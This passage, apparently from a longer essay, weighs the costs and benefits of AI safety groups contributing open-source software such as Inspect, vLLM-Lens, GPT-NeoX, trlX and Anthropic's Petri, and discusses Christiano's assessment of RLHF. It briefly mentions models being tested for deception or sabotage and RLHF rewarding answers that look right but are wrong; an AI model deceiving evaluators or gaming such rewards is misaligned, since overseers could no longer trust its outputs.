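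METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, moved from its own testing software to Inspect. This suggests that Inspect met a real need, but also that METR could have managed without it. Phang and colleagues describe an earlier tool, EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, which many groups use to test language models. Inspect added more for tests of agents than for simple lists of questions, where it largely displaced other tools.

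Developers can also use evaluation frameworks such as Inspect to improve their models. A team that tests two training recipes can keep the one that makes its agent better at hacking. But a framework doesn't make any model faster, and developers have many other ways to measure coding ability. An organization could do more for safety relative to capability by contributing tests for deception or sabotage, which fewer customers pay for.

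Tools for reading a model's internal states do even better on the four quantities. vLLM-Lens made some safety experiments much faster but did almost nothing for developers who only want to serve customers. It also filled a gap for the largest models, and without it researchers might have waited a long time for someone else to write one.

Such tools need continued work after release because they depend on the inner workings of an engine that keeps changing. In autumn 2026, vLLM's developers deleted the older of its two systems for running models, removing 37,000 lines of code. Any plugin that relied on the old system would stop working with new versions unless someone updated it. If an organization publishes a plugin and doesn't maintain it, the plugin may last less than a year.

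An organization can also add safety methods directly to a training library. Suppose a new method takes a team four weeks to write, but only an hour to switch on once it is in the library. Many teams that would never have written it themselves will then use it. If it is on by default, even teams that have never heard of it will use it, unless it slows their training enough that they look for the cause and turn it off.

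### GPT-NeoX and trlX

EleutherAI wrote the GPT-NeoX library to train its 20-billion-parameter model and kept using the library afterward. Stability AI, which helped fund EleutherAI, used it for some of its own StableLM models, and American national laboratories have used it too. NVIDIA and Microsoft had already published most of the difficult parts, so these users could probably have found another way to train their models. GPT-NeoX mainly saved them the work of putting the parts together.

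The clearest safety benefit came from EleutherAI's own use of the library. In 2023 EleutherAI used GPT-NeoX to train Pythia, a family of 16 models, and published 154 saved states of each so that researchers could see how models change during training. Companies had little commercial reason to publish such models. Researchers have since used Pythia to study how models memorize text, and in early work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's activations into parts that people can interpret.

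This benefit required EleutherAI to have a training library, but not to publish it. Publishing it let others check and repeat the training, which matters for research. It also helped companies like Stability AI build products.

CarperAI, a laboratory within EleutherAI, wrote trlX, a library for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model trains on the second one's scores. Castricato (2023) explains in *trlX* that the usual training algorithm is hard to write and scale up. The library could train models of more than 70 billion parameters and split them across many chips in several ways.

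CarperAI built trlX from a copy of TRL, Hugging Face's library, and extended it to larger models. Stability AI released StableVicuna, a chatbot trained with trlX, in April 2023. That month Microsoft published DeepSpeed-Chat, which did much the same job as trlX, and Hugging Face continued to develop TRL. Developers now favor libraries such as verl and slime, which came from other groups.

trlX therefore seems to have been ahead of its replacements by months rather than years. It gave academics and small companies a way to study a method that the leading laboratories already used. But no well-known safety result appears to have depended on it, and a library for making chatbots more useful was always going to attract people who wanted to sell chatbots.

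### Christiano's assessment of human feedback

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and in 2023 he assessed whether this work had done more harm than good. He had wanted to get this simple method working so that researchers could study its failures and try more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people judge answers too hard to judge alone. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

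He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not one of the top 10. He put the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent, or a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. By comparison, 1.5 days seems far too high an estimate for a single 5% kernel.

Critics thought Christiano had left out most of the damage. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and one critic guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano answered that such an increase, out of a total of $200–500 billion, might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He also thought ChatGPT would have been nearly as successful if it had been trained on good examples of conversation instead. The critic disagreed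 and pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved badly and had apparently not been trained with RLHF.

Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters. The kernel example supports him. If others would have done the same work anyway, its benefit and its harm are both smaller, but that doesn't determine which is larger.

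Nearly every chatbot developer has used RLHF or something close to it. The method made models better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and gave safety researchers realistic failures to study. It hasn't solved the harder problem Christiano had in mind, which is that people can reward an answer that looks right but isn't. He acknowledged this and wrote that improving RLHF isn't automatically good for safety.

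He also made his estimate before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason. This kind of training usually scores answers automatically instead of asking people to judge them, but it grew partly out of the same software and experience. If that connection was important, his estimate of a few days is too low.

### What the contributor gets and pays

Contributing may be worthwhile for what the organization itself gains. Engineers who work on vLLM learn how large models run in practice, which helps them design tests and safeguards that operators will accept. EleutherAI trained people this way, and Phang and colleagues report that some newcomers with hardly any background in computer science were leading research projects or doing core work within weeks.

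People who learn these skills don't always stay in safety research. Castricato led the team at CarperAI, became head of language models at Stability AI and later returned to EleutherAI. Some of the engineers an organization trains in fast inference will later work for companies that sell it.

Contributors can also gain influence over defaults. In July 2026, CERT/CC found that SGLang still used pickle for some of its internal messages by default, a behavior controlled by a single setting. Maintainers are more likely to accept a change to a default like this from someone whose work they know. If contributing the 5% kernel earned enough trust to add 1.5 days of safety progress in this way, the kernel's total benefit would rise to 1.8 days and the threshold for X would rise from 0.2 to 1.2.

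That would reverse the conclusion for someone with an X of 1, so it is tempting to overestimate the number. Hendrycks's warning about convenient estimates applies here. An organization that wants influence over security settings could also earn it by fixing security flaws, without speeding anyone up.

The drawbacks include the engineers' time and the upkeep. EleutherAI relied on volunteers, and Phang and colleagues admit that some lost interest, delivered late or never finished. Working in public also let better-funded groups publish EleutherAI's ideas first, sometimes without credit. Although EleutherAI thought carefully about what it released, it couldn't check every public discussion for potentially harmful information.

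If a safety organization asks governments to slow AI development while its own engineers make AI run faster, people may also take the request less seriously.

### What the leading laboratories contribute

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they want to make AI safe, and all have published free software. Much of what Anthropic has published is for safety research. In May 2025 it released tools for tracing how an open-weight model arrives at an answer. Participants in its fellowship program had developed them with an outside group. In October 2025 it released Petri, which has one AI system question another in many invented situations and look for deception or other bad behavior. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, software that the British government had paid for.

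Anthropic has also funded maintenance. In January 2026, the Python Software Foundation announced that Anthropic would contribute $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security. Nearly all AI libraries use Python, and a malicious package in its public collection could reach safety researchers as well as everyone else. Companies tend to neglect this kind of work, so the money probably displaces little that others would have funded.

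Other contributions make AI more useful. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other programs, helps anyone who builds agents. In 2021, OpenAI published Triton, a programming language for writing kernels without dealing with every detail of the chip. PyTorch now uses Triton to generate kernels automatically, and engineers at OpenAI's competitors write kernels in it, so it has almost certainly saved followers far more time than any single kernel that runs 5% faster could. Other tools for writing kernels would have appeared eventually, but perhaps not for a year or more.

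Google's JAX framework is a similar general-purpose contribution. Google DeepMind has also contributed a safety method. In October 2024, it added SynthID, its technique for marking AI-written text, to Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. The mark is a statistical pattern in word choice that a detector can look for. A developer can turn it on with a few lines of code, but it is off by default, and a scammer who runs an open-weight model has no reason to turn it on.

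The three companies keep most of their training and serving software private, and outsiders don't know whether they do so for safety or to stay ahead of competitors. Either motive would lead a company to publish Petri and keep its fastest kernels private. Neither motive explains as well why OpenAI published Triton, a programming language, though a company benefits when more engineers know the language it uses and more chipmakers support it.
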